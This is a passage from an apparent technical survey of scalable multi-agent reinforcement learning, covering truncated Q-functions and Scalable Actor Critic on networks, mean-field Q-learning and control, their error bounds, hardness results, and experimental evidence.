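$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P^i(s'^i \mid s^{\mathcal{N}_i}, a^i)$$

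Each agent also has a local reward $r^i(s^i, a^i)$, and the team maximises the discounted average of these rewards over all agents. In an epidemic model, for example, each node is either susceptible or infected. Its chance of infection depends on how many neighbours are infected and on its own control measure, such as its vaccination level. Its reward is 1 for being healthy, minus the cost of the measure. In a traffic model, each road has queues of cars waiting to turn, and its reward is minus the length of those queues.

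Every agent follows a localised policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid s^i)$, which depends only on that agent's state. The analysis carries over, with small changes of notation, if policies also depend on neighbours' states or if neighbours' actions affect an agent's next state and reward. Controllers in a large network can rarely see all of it, so the restriction is realistic, but the best localised joint policy may be worse than the best one with full information. The guarantees below apply only to localised policies. They also assume that each agent has its own reward, which removes much of the credit-assignment problem.

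### Influence travels one link per step

Because the team's objective is an average of local rewards, its Q-function is an average too: $Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Q^i$, where $Q^i$ is the expected discounted sum of agent $i$'s own rewards. Each $Q^i$ still depends on every agent's state and action. The *exponential decay property* limits that dependence. It holds if there are constants $c$ and $\rho < 1$ such that, for every localised joint policy, every agent $i$ and every distance $k$,

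$$\bigl|Q^i(s, a) - Q^i(\tilde s, \tilde a)\bigr| \le c\,\rho^{k+1}$$

whenever $(s,a)$ and $(\tilde s, \tilde a)$ agree for all agents within $k$ links of agent $i$.

Discounting alone is enough, as a short argument shows. The argument begins with two initial situations that agree within $k$ links of agent $i$ but may differ anywhere beyond that.

1. Agent $i$'s state after one step depends on the starting states of its neighbours. After $t$ steps, it depends on the starting situation within $t$ links.
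2. From step 0 to step $k$, agent $i$ therefore has the same expected rewards in both cases.
3. From step $k+1$ onwards the rewards may differ, but by at most $\bar r$ per step if they lie between 0 and $\bar r$. With discounting, these differences add up to at most $\bar r\,(\gamma^{k+1} + \gamma^{k+2} + \dots) = \bar r\,\gamma^{k+1}/(1-\gamma)$.

The property therefore holds with $\rho = \gamma$ and $c = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$ in every such network, however strong the links are. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the largest possible value of $Q^i$ is 10, and the bound is 5.3 at $k = 5$, 1.1 at $k = 20$ and 0.13 at $k = 40$. These worst-case figures allow for a distant change that, once its influence arrives, permanently raises agent $i$'s reward from 0 to 1.

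### Scalable Actor Critic

Qu, Wierman and Li's Scalable Actor Critic algorithm gives each agent a *truncated Q-function* $\hat Q^i$, which takes as input only the states and actions of agents within $k$ links. $\hat Q^i$ is a weighted average of the true $Q^i$ over the states and actions of all agents further away. By the decay property, changing those distant states and actions changes $Q^i$ by at most $c\rho^{k+1}$, so $\hat Q^i$ is within $c\rho^{k+1}$ of $Q^i$ for any choice of weights.

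Agent $i$'s exact policy gradient would need the Q-functions of the whole team. The truncated gradient uses only those of agents nearby:

$$\hat h^i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \text{ within } k \text{ links of } i} \hat Q^j\;\nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid s^i)\Bigr]$$

All the error comes from using $\hat Q^j$ in place of $Q^j$. Leaving out the distant agents adds none, because when agent $j$ is more than $k$ links from agent $i$, $a^i$ is not an input to $\hat Q^j$, so $\hat Q^j$ acts like a baseline and contributes zero on average.

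Training repeats four steps:

1. All agents keep their policies fixed and act for $T$ steps.
2. After each step, agent $i$ corrects the table entry for the neighbourhood it has just seen, moving $\hat Q^i$ a fraction of the way towards $r^i + \gamma \hat Q^i$ at the next step's states and actions.
3. Agent $i$ collects the values $\hat Q^j$ from the agents within $k$ links and estimates its truncated gradient.
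4. All agents take a gradient step at the same time, and the steps shrink from round to round.

Each agent stores its policy and one table. During training, it exchanges states, actions and table values with agents up to $k$ links away, and afterwards it exchanges nothing. With $k = 0$ the agents exchange nothing during training either, and the algorithm reduces to independent actor-critic learners.

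Step 1 gives the critic a fixed target, which MADDPG's critics lack. Step 2 is an approximation because it treats the neighbourhood as the whole state, although agents just outside it also affect what happens next. Qu and colleagues prove that the estimates still settle near the true values. They also prove that, with high probability, the squared norm of the gradient, averaged over the rounds, falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds until it reaches a floor proportional to $\rho^{k+1}$. The number of rounds needed does not grow exponentially with $N$.

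Like the guarantees for potential games, this one ensures only an approximate stationary point, where the return is nearly flat. Mutual "keep" on the parcel line is such a point.

The constants in the guarantee are large. The figures of 5.3, 1.1 and 0.13 describe an ideal truncated table. For the table the algorithm learns, the bound is $2/(1-\gamma)^2$ times as large, a factor of 200 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and it drops below 10, the largest possible value, only at $k = 50$. The floor on the squared gradient is non-trivial only from $k = 67$. The theorem shows how the error scales with $k$ and that team size does not enter exponentially, but it gives no assurance about a radius of 1 or 2, which is the practical range.

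### What a larger radius costs

The table has one entry for every combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood. On a line, $2k+1$ agents lie within $k$ links of an agent in the middle. On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, the number is $2k^2 + 2k + 1$.

| $k$ | Error bound, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Line, 2 states and 2 actions | Line, 10 states and 5 actions | Grid, 2 states and 2 actions |
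|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 4 | 50 | 4 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 64 | 125,000 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 1,024 | $3 \times 10^8$ | $7 \times 10^7$ |
| 5 | 5.3 | 4 million | $5 \times 10^{18}$ | $5 \times 10^{36}$ |
| 20 | 1.1 | $5 \times 10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{69}$ | about $10^{506}$ |

None of these sizes depends on $N$. At $k = 1$, a line of 10,000 robots with ten states and five actions each needs 10,000 tables of 125,000 entries, which fit on an ordinary computer. A joint table would have $50^{10{,}000}$ entries. However, no row has both a small worst-case error and a table small enough to use.

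A larger table also requires more data. Qu and colleagues assume that under any policy, every combination of states and actions in a neighbourhood recurs with probability at least $\sigma$. When there are many combinations, $\sigma$ must be tiny, and the number of steps needed grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$.

### Weak links, and rewards without a discount

Truncation becomes more attractive when a distant agent's influence mostly fades before it arrives. Qu and colleagues prove that if the effect of the starting point on each agent's own state and action decays at a rate $\mu^t$ under every policy, the property holds with $\rho = \gamma\mu$ instead of $\rho = \gamma$.

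*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (Qu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition that one can check link by link. Let $C_{ij}$ be the most that a change in agent $j$'s current state can shift the distribution of agent $i$'s next state, where 0 means no effect and 1 means complete control. $C_{ii}$ measures the effect of the agent's own state and action together. If $\sum_j C_{ij} \le \rho < 1$ for every agent $i$, the discounted decay rate is $\gamma\rho$. For $\rho = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error bound at $k = 2$ is 0.17, compared with 7.3 in the table.

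The same condition matters more without discounting. Engineers often care about the long-run average reward, such as the throughput of a communication network. Without $\gamma$, nothing shrinks the later differences in step 3 of the proof above. No other argument can work in general either, because average-reward networks can encode NP-hard problems such as graph colouring. Under the condition on $C_{ij}$, however, the decay property holds at rate $\rho$. A version of Scalable Actor Critic that also tracks each agent's average reward then approaches an approximate stationary point, but the guarantee gives no finite-time bound.

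The condition is hard to meet. If an agent's own state and action can shift its next state by 0.5 and each neighbour can shift it by 0.2, the total is 0.9 on a line, which meets the condition, but 1.3 on a square grid, which does not. A robot that reliably moves where it chooses has $C_{ii} = 1$ and violates the condition even without neighbours. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the decay property held widely in the average-reward paper's randomly generated problems.

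### A line of eight nodes and a wireless grid

Qu, Wierman and Li first tested the algorithm on a line of eight nodes, each with two states and two actions, with $\gamma = 0.7$. Only node 1 earns a reward, which is 1 for each step it spends in state 1. It is in state 1 exactly when node 2 was in state 1 one step earlier. Nodes 2 to 7 can enter state 1 only by choosing action 1, which succeeds with certainty if their right-hand neighbour is in state 1 and with probability 0.8 if it is not. The best joint policy is for every node to choose action 1.

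Performance improved with $k$, but only slightly beyond $k = 1$. The gap to the best return shrank exponentially until about $k = 4$, where it was around 0.001 and noise obscured any further trend.

The rules of the game explain this apparent success of truncation with a distant reward. Only node 1 earns a reward, so every other node's table stays at zero. With $k = 1$, only nodes 1 and 2 receive a non-zero gradient, and the others never learn. Their failure to learn hardly matters, because node 2 can reach state 1 at least 80% of the time by itself. Each link passes on only a fifth of a disturbance, so the figure rises to at least 96% if node 3 also learns, and to 99% if node 4 does too.

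In the second, more applied test, 36 users on a 6-by-6 grid send packets through access points at the corners of their blocks. A packet expires after two steps, and if two users pick the same access point, neither gets through. Scalable Actor Critic beat a rule based on the ALOHA protocol, in which users send at random times, even though the rule was given each access point's success rate and the learners were not. Radii of $k = 1$ and $k = 2$ both beat independent learners ($k = 0$), and $k = 2$ was slightly better than $k = 1$. The results were similar with users scattered at random over the blocks.

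A user in the middle of this grid shares access points with eight others. With four possible queue states and five actions per user, a full table has about $5 \times 10^{11}$ entries at $k = 1$ and $3 \times 10^{32}$ at $k = 2$. Training can have visited only a tiny fraction of these entries, so the theorem does not explain the good result. The test still shows that a little information from neighbours helps when they compete for the same channel.

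### One reward at the far end

The parcel line is also a network. Each robot's state is whether it holds the parcel, and its next state depends on its own action and on whether the robot before it passes the parcel. In this version there is no deadline, and the only reward is 1, which robot $N$ earns when it passes the parcel out of the line.

Every truncated Q-function except robot $N$'s is then zero. Robot 1's truncated gradient sums the Q-functions of robots within $k$ links, and robot $N$ is $N-1$ links away. If $k < N-1$, robot 1's gradient is therefore exactly zero and its policy never changes.

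With ten robots and $k = 3$, robots 7 to 10 can learn to pass, while robots 1 to 6 keep their initial policies. If all ten start out passing half the time, training raises the expected discounted reward at $\gamma = 0.9$ from 0.15 to 0.22, compared with 0.39 when every robot always passes. If one of the first six robots starts out always keeping the parcel, the team never receives a reward, however long it trains.

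The decay property still holds on the parcel line, but its error bound at $k = 8$ is 3.9 and the whole delivery is worth only 0.39, so a gradient of zero counts as accurate. The bound compares the error with a possible value of 10, while discounting makes the distant reward small. That distant reward is the only one there is, so an idle distant node can eliminate all reward on the parcel line, whereas it reduces the reward only a little in the eight-node line.

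Raising $k$ to $N - 1$ restores the gradient, but the table then has $4^N$ entries, about a million for ten robots and a trillion for twenty. Most of these combinations can never occur, because there is only one parcel, but a plain table doesn't encode that constraint. A team reward that depends on the joint state doesn't fit the model, because no agent's reward then depends only on its own neighbourhood.

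### Dense graphs and changing links

On a complete graph, where every agent is linked to every other, $k = 1$ covers the whole team and the table's size is again exponential in $N$. Qu and colleagues note that even specifying one agent's transition law then takes exponentially many numbers, and they expect that progress needs more structure. Mean-field methods assume one such structure, in which only the average of the neighbours matters.

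Links also change. A radio transmission can interfere with receivers beyond the range at which it can deliver a packet, and users move around. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems*, model this by drawing a new random set of active links at every step. An agent's next state and reward then depend on whichever agents are linked to it at that moment. The error bound becomes

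$$\mu(k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma^{X}\bigr],$$

where $X$ is the number of steps that influence from beyond distance $k$ needs to reach the agent's reward.

How fast $\mu(k)$ falls depends on the long links. If influence can cover at most three units of distance per step, the decay is still exponential, but at rate $\gamma^{1/3}$, so $k$ must be three times as large for the same error. If links can be any length but their probability falls exponentially with distance, the error falls almost exponentially, as $\rho^{k/\log k}$, provided the number of agents at distance $k$ grows only polynomially. In "small-world" social networks, the probability of a link falls only as a power of the distance, so the error can fall no faster than a power of $k$.

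The algorithm barely changes. Lin and colleagues also tightened the analysis of the critic, so that at $\gamma = 0.9$ on a fixed graph its error bound falls below 10 at about $k = 22$ instead of 50. In return, they assume that the whole network settles into one long-run distribution that gives every joint state and action nonzero probability. The links must also be drawn independently at each step. This rules out moving vehicles, which keep most of their neighbours from one step to the next, and they leave such cases open.

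### Smaller inputs than a full table

A table needs a finite list of states, which a room temperature does not have. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs*, replace it with a weighted sum of features. Suppose the transition probability splits into an inner product of two vectors, one for the present and one for the next state:

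$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \phi(s,a)^{\top} \mu(s')$$

The expected value of the next state is then $\phi(s,a)$ multiplied by a fixed vector of weights, so the Q-function is the immediate reward plus a weighted sum of the features. This doesn't help for a whole network, because $d$ features per agent can multiply to $d^N$ for the team. Because of the decay property, however, it is enough to split the transitions of a neighbourhood into features and weights. If the dynamics are known and the noise is Gaussian, cosines with random frequencies can serve as features, and the number required depends on the neighbourhood, not on $N$. The critic's error then comes from truncation, limited data and imperfect features.

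In a simulated building with 50 heating zones, this method came closer to the optimal controller as each zone's policy used information from a wider area, and it converged faster than neural-network critics. In a second test, agents had to bring 20 coupled oscillators to a common frequency without knowing the dynamics. This time the method used neural-network critics, trained to predict local transitions as well as values. Agents with these critics earned significantly more reward than agents whose critics were trained without the transition objective. Each agent had only two neighbours in both tests, so neither test shows how the method performs when agents have many neighbours.

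*Causality Meets Locality*, by Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025), reduces the inputs by removing irrelevant state components. An agent's state usually has several components, many of which don't affect a given neighbour's reward. The method learns from data which components influence which, then works backwards from agent $i$'s reward. It keeps the components that affect the reward directly, then those that affect the kept components one step earlier, and so on for $k$ steps. The error bound is $2\bar r\gamma^{k+1}/(1-\gamma)$, twice the bound for plain truncation. If nine neighbours each have three binary components and only one of the three matters, the number of neighbourhood states falls from 134 million to 512. On the parcel line, each robot has only one component and it matters, so the method would remove nothing.

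The same structure helps with transfer to new environments. Liang and colleagues assume that all environments share the same pattern of influences and differ only in a hidden factor for each agent. They train one shared policy on several environments, with the factor as an input. In a new environment, the agents estimate the factor from a few episodes and then use the policy without retraining it. On two benchmarks, this method adapted faster than both learning from scratch and conventional adaptation methods. The guarantee holds only if the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training ones.

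### A thousand agents that share only a limit

In Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus for Separable Dynamics*, agents do not affect each other's states or rewards and are connected only by a limit on the team's average use of some resource. The paper's example is a district where buildings with solar panels and batteries buy electricity separately but must together stay below the grid's capacity.

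The method puts a price $\lambda$ on the resource. Each agent trains alone to maximise its own reward minus $\lambda$ times its consumption, with $\lambda$ as an extra input that varies during training, so a single policy covers every price. Once deployed, each agent $i$ keeps its own copy $\lambda^i$ and repeats two updates. It first compares its consumption with an equal share of the limit $c$:

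$$\lambda^i \leftarrow \max\Bigl(0,\ \lambda^i + \alpha\,\bigl(\text{consumption}^i - c/N\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Then it moves $\lambda^i$ part of the way towards the average of its neighbours' copies. Unlike Scalable Actor Critic, this method needs communication after training, though each agent sends only one number per neighbour per step. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues prove that the copies stay close together, and that the limit is nearly met if the policies are good and respond smoothly to the price.

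One test used a network in which two buildings had twice the demand of the others and consumption was limited to 27% of peak demand. When neighbours exchanged prices, their copies of the price converged, and the buildings met both the limit and their demand. The other buildings' spare capacity lowered the common price, and the operating cost was within 0.2% of that of a centralised controller. Without the exchange, consumption also stayed below the limit, but only because buildings postponed demand indefinitely. The two high-demand buildings could not meet their demand within an equal share of the limit, so their prices rose to the maximum of 15.

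The method ran with 1,000 agents. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues list 25 agents as the largest team in the average-reward work on networks, and at most 20 for methods that impose constraints on agents with coupled dynamics. The team sizes aren't directly comparable because the buildings don't affect one another's states. Each building trains in an environment that stays fixed while the others learn, so the number of joint actions doesn't affect training. The 25 wireless users in the average-reward test, however, can block each other's packets at every step.

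## Mean-field methods: replacing the others by their average

Localised policies are practical when each agent has few neighbours, but in rush-hour traffic every driver slows every other driver a little. Suppose $N$ drivers choose between two roads. Road B always takes 60 minutes, and road A takes $60x$ minutes if a share $x$ of the drivers choose it. A driver's travel time depends on their own choice and on $x$, but not on which other drivers chose road A. A thousand drivers have $2^{1000}$ joint actions, about $10^{301}$, but only 1,001 possible values of $x$.

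In mean-field methods, each agent responds to the *mean field*, the population's distribution over states and actions, or sometimes just the average action. The idea comes from statistical physics, where it describes large systems of identical particles.

### Selfish drivers and a planner

The two-road problem has different solutions for selfish drivers and for a planner. If each driver minimises its own time, everyone ends up on road A, which then takes 60 minutes, and nobody gains by moving to road B. A planner who minimises the average time, $60(x^2 + 1 - x)$ minutes, sends half the drivers down each road, which cuts the average to 45 minutes. The selfish drivers play a *mean-field game*, and the planner solves a *mean-field control* problem.

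In most applications the agents also have states that change over time. Let $\mu_t(s)$ be the share of the population in state $s$ at step $t$. If everyone follows policy $\pi$, then in an infinite population

$$\mu_{t+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} \mu_t(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a, \mu_t)$$

An equilibrium of a mean-field game is a policy together with a sequence of distributions. The policy is a best response to the distributions, and the distributions are the ones that arise when everyone follows the policy. Because the population is infinite, one agent can't change the distributions and takes them as given. Zhang and colleagues describe its task as a single-agent decision process that changes over time with the mean field $\mu$. The other agents' learning affects that process only through $\mu$.

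A planner can't take $\mu$ as given, because a change of policy changes everyone's behaviour and so changes $\mu$. Teams with a shared objective need this version. Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, turn it into a Markov decision process with a single decision-maker. Its state is the whole distribution $\mu$. Its action is a rule $h$ that assigns each individual state a distribution over actions. The Q-function satisfies

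$$Q(\mu, h) = r(\mu, h) + \gamma \max_{h'} Q(\Phi(\mu, h), h')$$

where $r$ is the average reward and $\Phi(\mu, h)$ the next distribution. Individual randomness averages out in an infinite population, so the next distribution is certain, and Q-learning no longer needs a small learning rate to smooth out noise.

### Mean-field Q-learning, step by step

Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, brought the idea to ordinary Q-learning. Their starting point is a joint Q-function $Q^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$ for each agent $i$, which is too large to learn. The method shrinks it and then learns the smaller function:

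1. Split the joint Q-function into pairs. If agent $i$ has $n_i$ neighbours, its Q-value is taken to be the average of $n_i$ terms $q^i(s, a^i, a^j)$, each involving only one neighbour $j$.
2. Write each neighbour's action as a vector with a 1 for the chosen action and 0 elsewhere. The average of these vectors, $\bar a^i$, lists the share of neighbours that chose each action.
3. Replace every $a^j$ by $\bar a^i$, which leaves a single function $Q^i(s, a^i, \bar a^i)$.
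4. Choose actions by a softmax, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability:

$$\pi^i(a \mid s, \bar a^i) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, Q^i(s, a, \bar a^i)\bigr)}{\sum_b \exp\bigl(\beta\, Q^i(s, b, \bar a^i)\bigr)}$$

5. After each step, move $Q^i(s, a^i, \bar a^i)$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $r^i + \gamma v^i(s')$, where $v^i(s')$ is the expected Q-value of the next state under the current policies.

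The paper's softmax has a minus sign in front of $\beta$, which would favour the worst actions and looks like a slip. Step 4 is also circular, since each agent's choice depends on its neighbours' choices and theirs depend on its own. The agents avoid this by choosing actions based on the previous round's mean action, then computing a new mean.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the update on a 3-by-3 grid whose edges wrap around, so that each agent has four neighbours. Each agent chooses up or down and earns −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 when none, one, two, three or all four neighbours make the same choice. If an agent and all its neighbours choose down, its current estimate for that case is 0.82 and $\alpha = 0.1$, then its new estimate is $0.82 + 0.1 \times (2 - 0.82) \approx 0.94$. The agent's table has ten entries, two actions times five possible shares of neighbours choosing up, while a table over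 all nine agents' actions would have 512.

The split into pairs in step 1 rules out games in which one neighbour's effect depends on what another does, such as a game where a door opens only if two neighbours push together. Step 3 need not add any error. The pair function matters only at the vectors that represent actual actions, so one can always extend it linearly between them, and the average of a linear function's values equals its value at the average. A curved function leaves a remainder, which Yang and colleagues bound, and they argue that the remainders of similar neighbours tend to cancel.

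In practice, a neural network represents $Q^i(s, a^i, \bar a^i)$ and can depend on the average in any way, so the algorithm can handle some games that its derivation doesn't cover. However, *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the average covers the neighbours' actions but not their states, unlike the mean field in mean-field games and control.

### What the convergence proof assumes

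Yang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the values of a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires the conditions that ordinary Q-learning needs, and policies that become greedy in the limit. It also assumes that, throughout training, the equilibrium of the one-step game defined by the current Q-values in each state is either the best outcome for every agent or a saddle point, where no agent gains by deviating and each agent does at least as well if the others deviate. The equilibrium $(b, b)$ of the climbing game is neither. Yang and colleagues call this assumption strong and report that their algorithm converged without it.

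The proof also places conflicting requirements on $\beta$. Alternating updates to the mean actions and policies converge to a single point if the softmax policy changes only slightly when the mean action changes, which requires a small $\beta$. A greedy policy, however, requires $\beta$ to grow without limit. The proof relies on both conditions, so it supports the algorithm less strongly than the theorem suggests.

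### The experiments of 2018

The best-known test is a battle on a grid between two armies of 64 agents each. An agent gets a reward of 5 for killing an enemy and 0.2 for attacking one. It loses 0.005 for each move and 0.1 for attacking an empty cell or being attacked. Yang and colleagues trained four algorithms by self-play for 2,000 rounds, then had them fight one another for 2,000 more. Mean-field Q-learning clearly beat independent Q-learning, and the ranking was the same with 8, 144 and 256 agents. But independent Q-learning beat the mean-field version of actor-critic, so the choice of base algorithm mattered at least as much as the average. Yang and colleagues left out MADDPG because its critic can't handle agents that die during the battle. Their comparison also predates the tuned versions of PPO that later overturned several rankings in StarCraft. The battle is good evidence only that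 the average helps an independent Q-learner.

In another test, the Gaussian squeeze, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and the team earns $x\,e^{-(x-400)^2/200^2}$, where $x$ is the sum. Every method did well with 100 agents, but only the mean-field methods learned with 500 and 1,000. The task suits these methods because the reward depends on the other agents only through their average.

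The rewards from random choices make the result harder to interpret. A hundred agents that choose at random add up to about 450, close to the best sum of 445, and earn about 98% of the maximum, so success at that size shows nothing. A thousand random agents add up to about 4,500, where the reward is on the order of $e^{-420}$, effectively zero. Knowing the average reduces noise but can't supply a reward signal where there is none. The mean-field teams probably succeeded partly because their initial choices were not fully random.

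Yang and colleagues also trained 400 agents to reproduce the Ising model, a model of magnetism in which neighbouring particles tend to align. The learned behaviour closely matched standard simulations, including the temperature at which overall alignment disappears.

### A hundred agents and ten thousand

A policy computed for infinitely many agents is slightly wrong for $N$ agents. Suppose the planner tells each driver to choose between the two roads by tossing a coin. The share on road A then differs from one half by about $0.5/\sqrt{N}$, and the average travel time is 45 minutes plus $15/N$ minutes. The error in travel time shrinks faster than the error in the share because travel time is flat around its minimum.

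Gu and colleagues prove a general bound for mean-field control. For any policy that reacts smoothly to the population, the average return of $N$ agents differs from the return in the limit by at most $C/\sqrt{N}$. The constant $C$ grows with the square roots of the numbers of states and actions that one agent has, because $N$ agents spread over more categories match a distribution less closely. The proof tracks $\delta_t$, the expected distance between the real distribution at step $t$ and the one in the limit:

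$$\delta_{t+1} \le g\,\delta_t + \frac{c}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad g = (1 + 2L_P)(1 + L_\Pi)$$

The term $c/\sqrt{N}$ is new sampling noise. $L_P$ measures how strongly the population influences an agent's transitions, and $L_\Pi$ how strongly it influences the policy. Old errors grow by the factor $g$ at each step and discounting shrinks their effect by $\gamma$, so the total stays finite only if $\gamma g < 1$. If the policy ignores the population, $L_P$ must be below 0.056 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and below about 0.005 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

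The table compares the two-road example with the general bound for agents that have ten states and five actions. It assumes $\gamma = 0.9$, $L_P = 0.02$, a policy that ignores the population, and rewards between 0 and 1 that respond to the population with strength 0.1.

| | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads: typical miss in the share on road A | 5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
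| Two roads: extra average travel time | 9 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| General bound: sampling noise in one step (at most 2) | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| General bound: gap in return (at most 10) | 254 | 25 |

Increasing the number of agents a hundredfold makes the bound ten times smaller. But the bound on the return is useless at both population sizes, and it drops below 10 only at about 64,000 agents. As with truncated Q-functions on a network, the theorem establishes how the error scales but gives little information about its size in a particular task.

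### When small imbalances grow

The condition $\gamma g < 1$ might be an artefact of the proof. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, show that for mean-field games something like it is unavoidable. They measure how much one agent in the real $N$-player game could gain by deviating while everyone else follows the mean-field solution. Let $L$ be the most by which one step can stretch the distance between two population distributions. For a game of $H$ steps the gain is at most of order

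$$\frac{H^2\,(L^H - 1)}{(L - 1)\sqrt{N}}$$

or $H^3/\sqrt{N}$ if $L = 1$. With $H = 10$ and $L = 2$, and leaving out constants, that is about $100{,}000/\sqrt{N}$, so it takes ten billion agents to bring the bound down to 1.

They also construct a game, with six states and two actions, in which the mean-field solution is that bad. Agents start out split between Left and Right, evenly in the infinite-population limit. Where an agent goes next depends on how the population has just split, and the response is so steep around one half that any imbalance grows about fivefold every two steps. An infinite population stays balanced. Among 10,000 agents, chance creates an imbalance of about 0.01, which grows to 0.05, then to 0.25, until the whole population is on one side. With a million agents, this takes only a round or two longer. From then on, the mean-field policy is wrong at every step, and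 the possible gain from deviating grows in proportion to $H$ unless $N$ is at least of order $2^H$.

In infinite-horizon discounted games, the mean-field solution has an error of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the population dynamics never increase the distance between two population distributions. Without this condition, the error in some games is at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the exponent is about −0.15, so having 100 times as many agents about halves this lower bound. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it reduces the bound by only about 6%.

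Stretching can't happen if each agent's transitions are independent of the population, as much of the finite-horizon theory assumes. This assumption may hold for drivers who only compete for road space, if their delay is counted as a negative reward, but it doesn't hold for people who follow the crowd.

### Infinitely many players can be as hard as two

A mean-field game has only one representative agent, which makes it look easy to solve. Yardim and colleagues prove that in general it isn't. Even with two steps, transitions that ignore the population, and rewards that are linear in the distribution, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that includes computing a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, and theorists conjecture that its hardest problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The proof hides a two-player game inside the population:

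1. Half the population starts in a state for player 1 and half in a state for player 2.
2. In the first step, each agent picks one of its player's strategies and moves to a state that records the choice. It earns nothing.
3. In the second step, each agent receives the average payoff of its strategy against the strategies that the other half chose.

An equilibrium of the population gives an equilibrium of the two-player game, so an efficient method for all such mean-field games would also solve all two-player games efficiently. With linear rewards, this result does not rule out an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. With more complicated rewards, Yardim and colleagues rule out a polynomial-time algorithm even at one fixed accuracy, unless the conjecture is false. In stationary games, even finding a distribution that a given policy leaves unchanged is PPAD-complete.

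The positive results rely on structure that these games lack. In finite-horizon games, algorithms reach an equilibrium if rewards are *monotone*, which roughly means that crowding makes a choice less attractive, as on road A. In stationary games, most known guarantees require a bonus for random behaviour, which shifts the equilibrium.

Mean-field control avoids the search for an equilibrium, but its state is a distribution. Gu and colleagues' algorithm learns Q-values on a grid of distributions and rules and interpolates between them. The size of the grid doesn't depend on $N$, but for an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ it grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A| - 1}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions each agent has. With two states, two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the grid has about 1,000 points. With ten states and five actions, it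 has about $10^{49}$. The method therefore suits large populations of agents with few states and actions. In a simulation of network congestion, it outperformed the other algorithms Gu and colleagues tested once there were more than 50 agents.

### Learning from a sample of the others

If only the share on road A matters, a driver can estimate it by asking a few other drivers. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Anand, Karmarkar and Qu, 2024) presents an algorithm based on this idea. The model has one global agent, such as a dispatcher, and $n$ identical local agents, such as warehouse robots. A local agent's next state depends on its own state and action and on the global agent's state. The team reward is the global agent's reward plus the average of the local agents' rewards.

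An exact method for $n$ agents would need a table over all the ways of distributing them among their combinations of state and action. If there are $z$ such combinations, the table has a factor of up to $n^z$, compared with $z^n$ for ordinary Q-learning. For 10,000 agents with two states and two actions each, $n^z$ is $10^{16}$. Anand and colleagues therefore train on a smaller team and use the result on the full one:

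1. Pick $k$ local agents, ignore the rest, and learn a Q-function for the global agent and these $k$ alone, with the average reward taken over the $k$.
2. When the full team acts, the global agent draws $k$ local agents at random at every step and chooses its action as if they were the whole population.
3. Each local agent likewise draws $k - 1 $ others at random and acts as if it and they were the whole population.

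The gap between this policy and the best one shrinks as $1/\sqrt{k}$, up to logarithmic factors, whatever $n$ is, just as an opinion poll's margin of error depends on the number of people asked and hardly at all on the size of the country. With $k = 100$ in the example, the factor $k^z$ is $10^8$ instead of $10^{16}$, and $1/\sqrt{k}$ is 0.1. With $k = 10$, the factor is 10,000 and $1/\sqrt{k}$ is about 0.3. Earlier methods such as V-learning avoid the exponential growth in joint actions but still scale with the number of joint states, while subsampling reduces both. In the experiments of Anand and colleagues, which include the Gaussian squeeze, the policies improved steadily as $k$ approached $n$.

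The saving requires every local agent to observe $k - 1$ randomly chosen others at each step, which takes communication after training. Even with only ten states and five actions, $k^z$ is still $10^{100}$ for $k = 100$. The model also assumes that local agents affect one another's states only through the global agent, which excludes the game with Left and Right, where each agent's next move depends directly on the crowd. This restriction helps to explain how the guarantee can hold without a condition like $\gamma g < 1$.

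### Where the theory stood in 2026

Carmona and Laurière (2026), in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*, set out the mathematics of mean-field control and learning algorithms for it. They note that the approach assumes that agents are interchangeable, at least statistically, that each agent has little influence on any other, and that the real distribution approaches the limiting one as $N$ grows, a property called propagation of chaos.

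Much of their book concerns *common noise*, random shocks that hit every agent at once. A snowstorm slows all drivers, and adding more drivers doesn't average out its effect. The mean field therefore stays random even in an infinite population, so the planner can't rely on a schedule fixed in advance and has to respond to the distribution as it changes.

The rate $1/\sqrt{N}$ holds for the average of one fixed quantity, such as travel time, given the shared shocks. The distance between whole distributions generally shrinks more slowly when each agent's state has many dimensions. Yardim and colleagues list an earlier result for continuous states of dimension $d$, with the rate $N^{-1/(d+4)}$. At that rate, with $d = 3$, a hundred times as many agents would only about halve the error.

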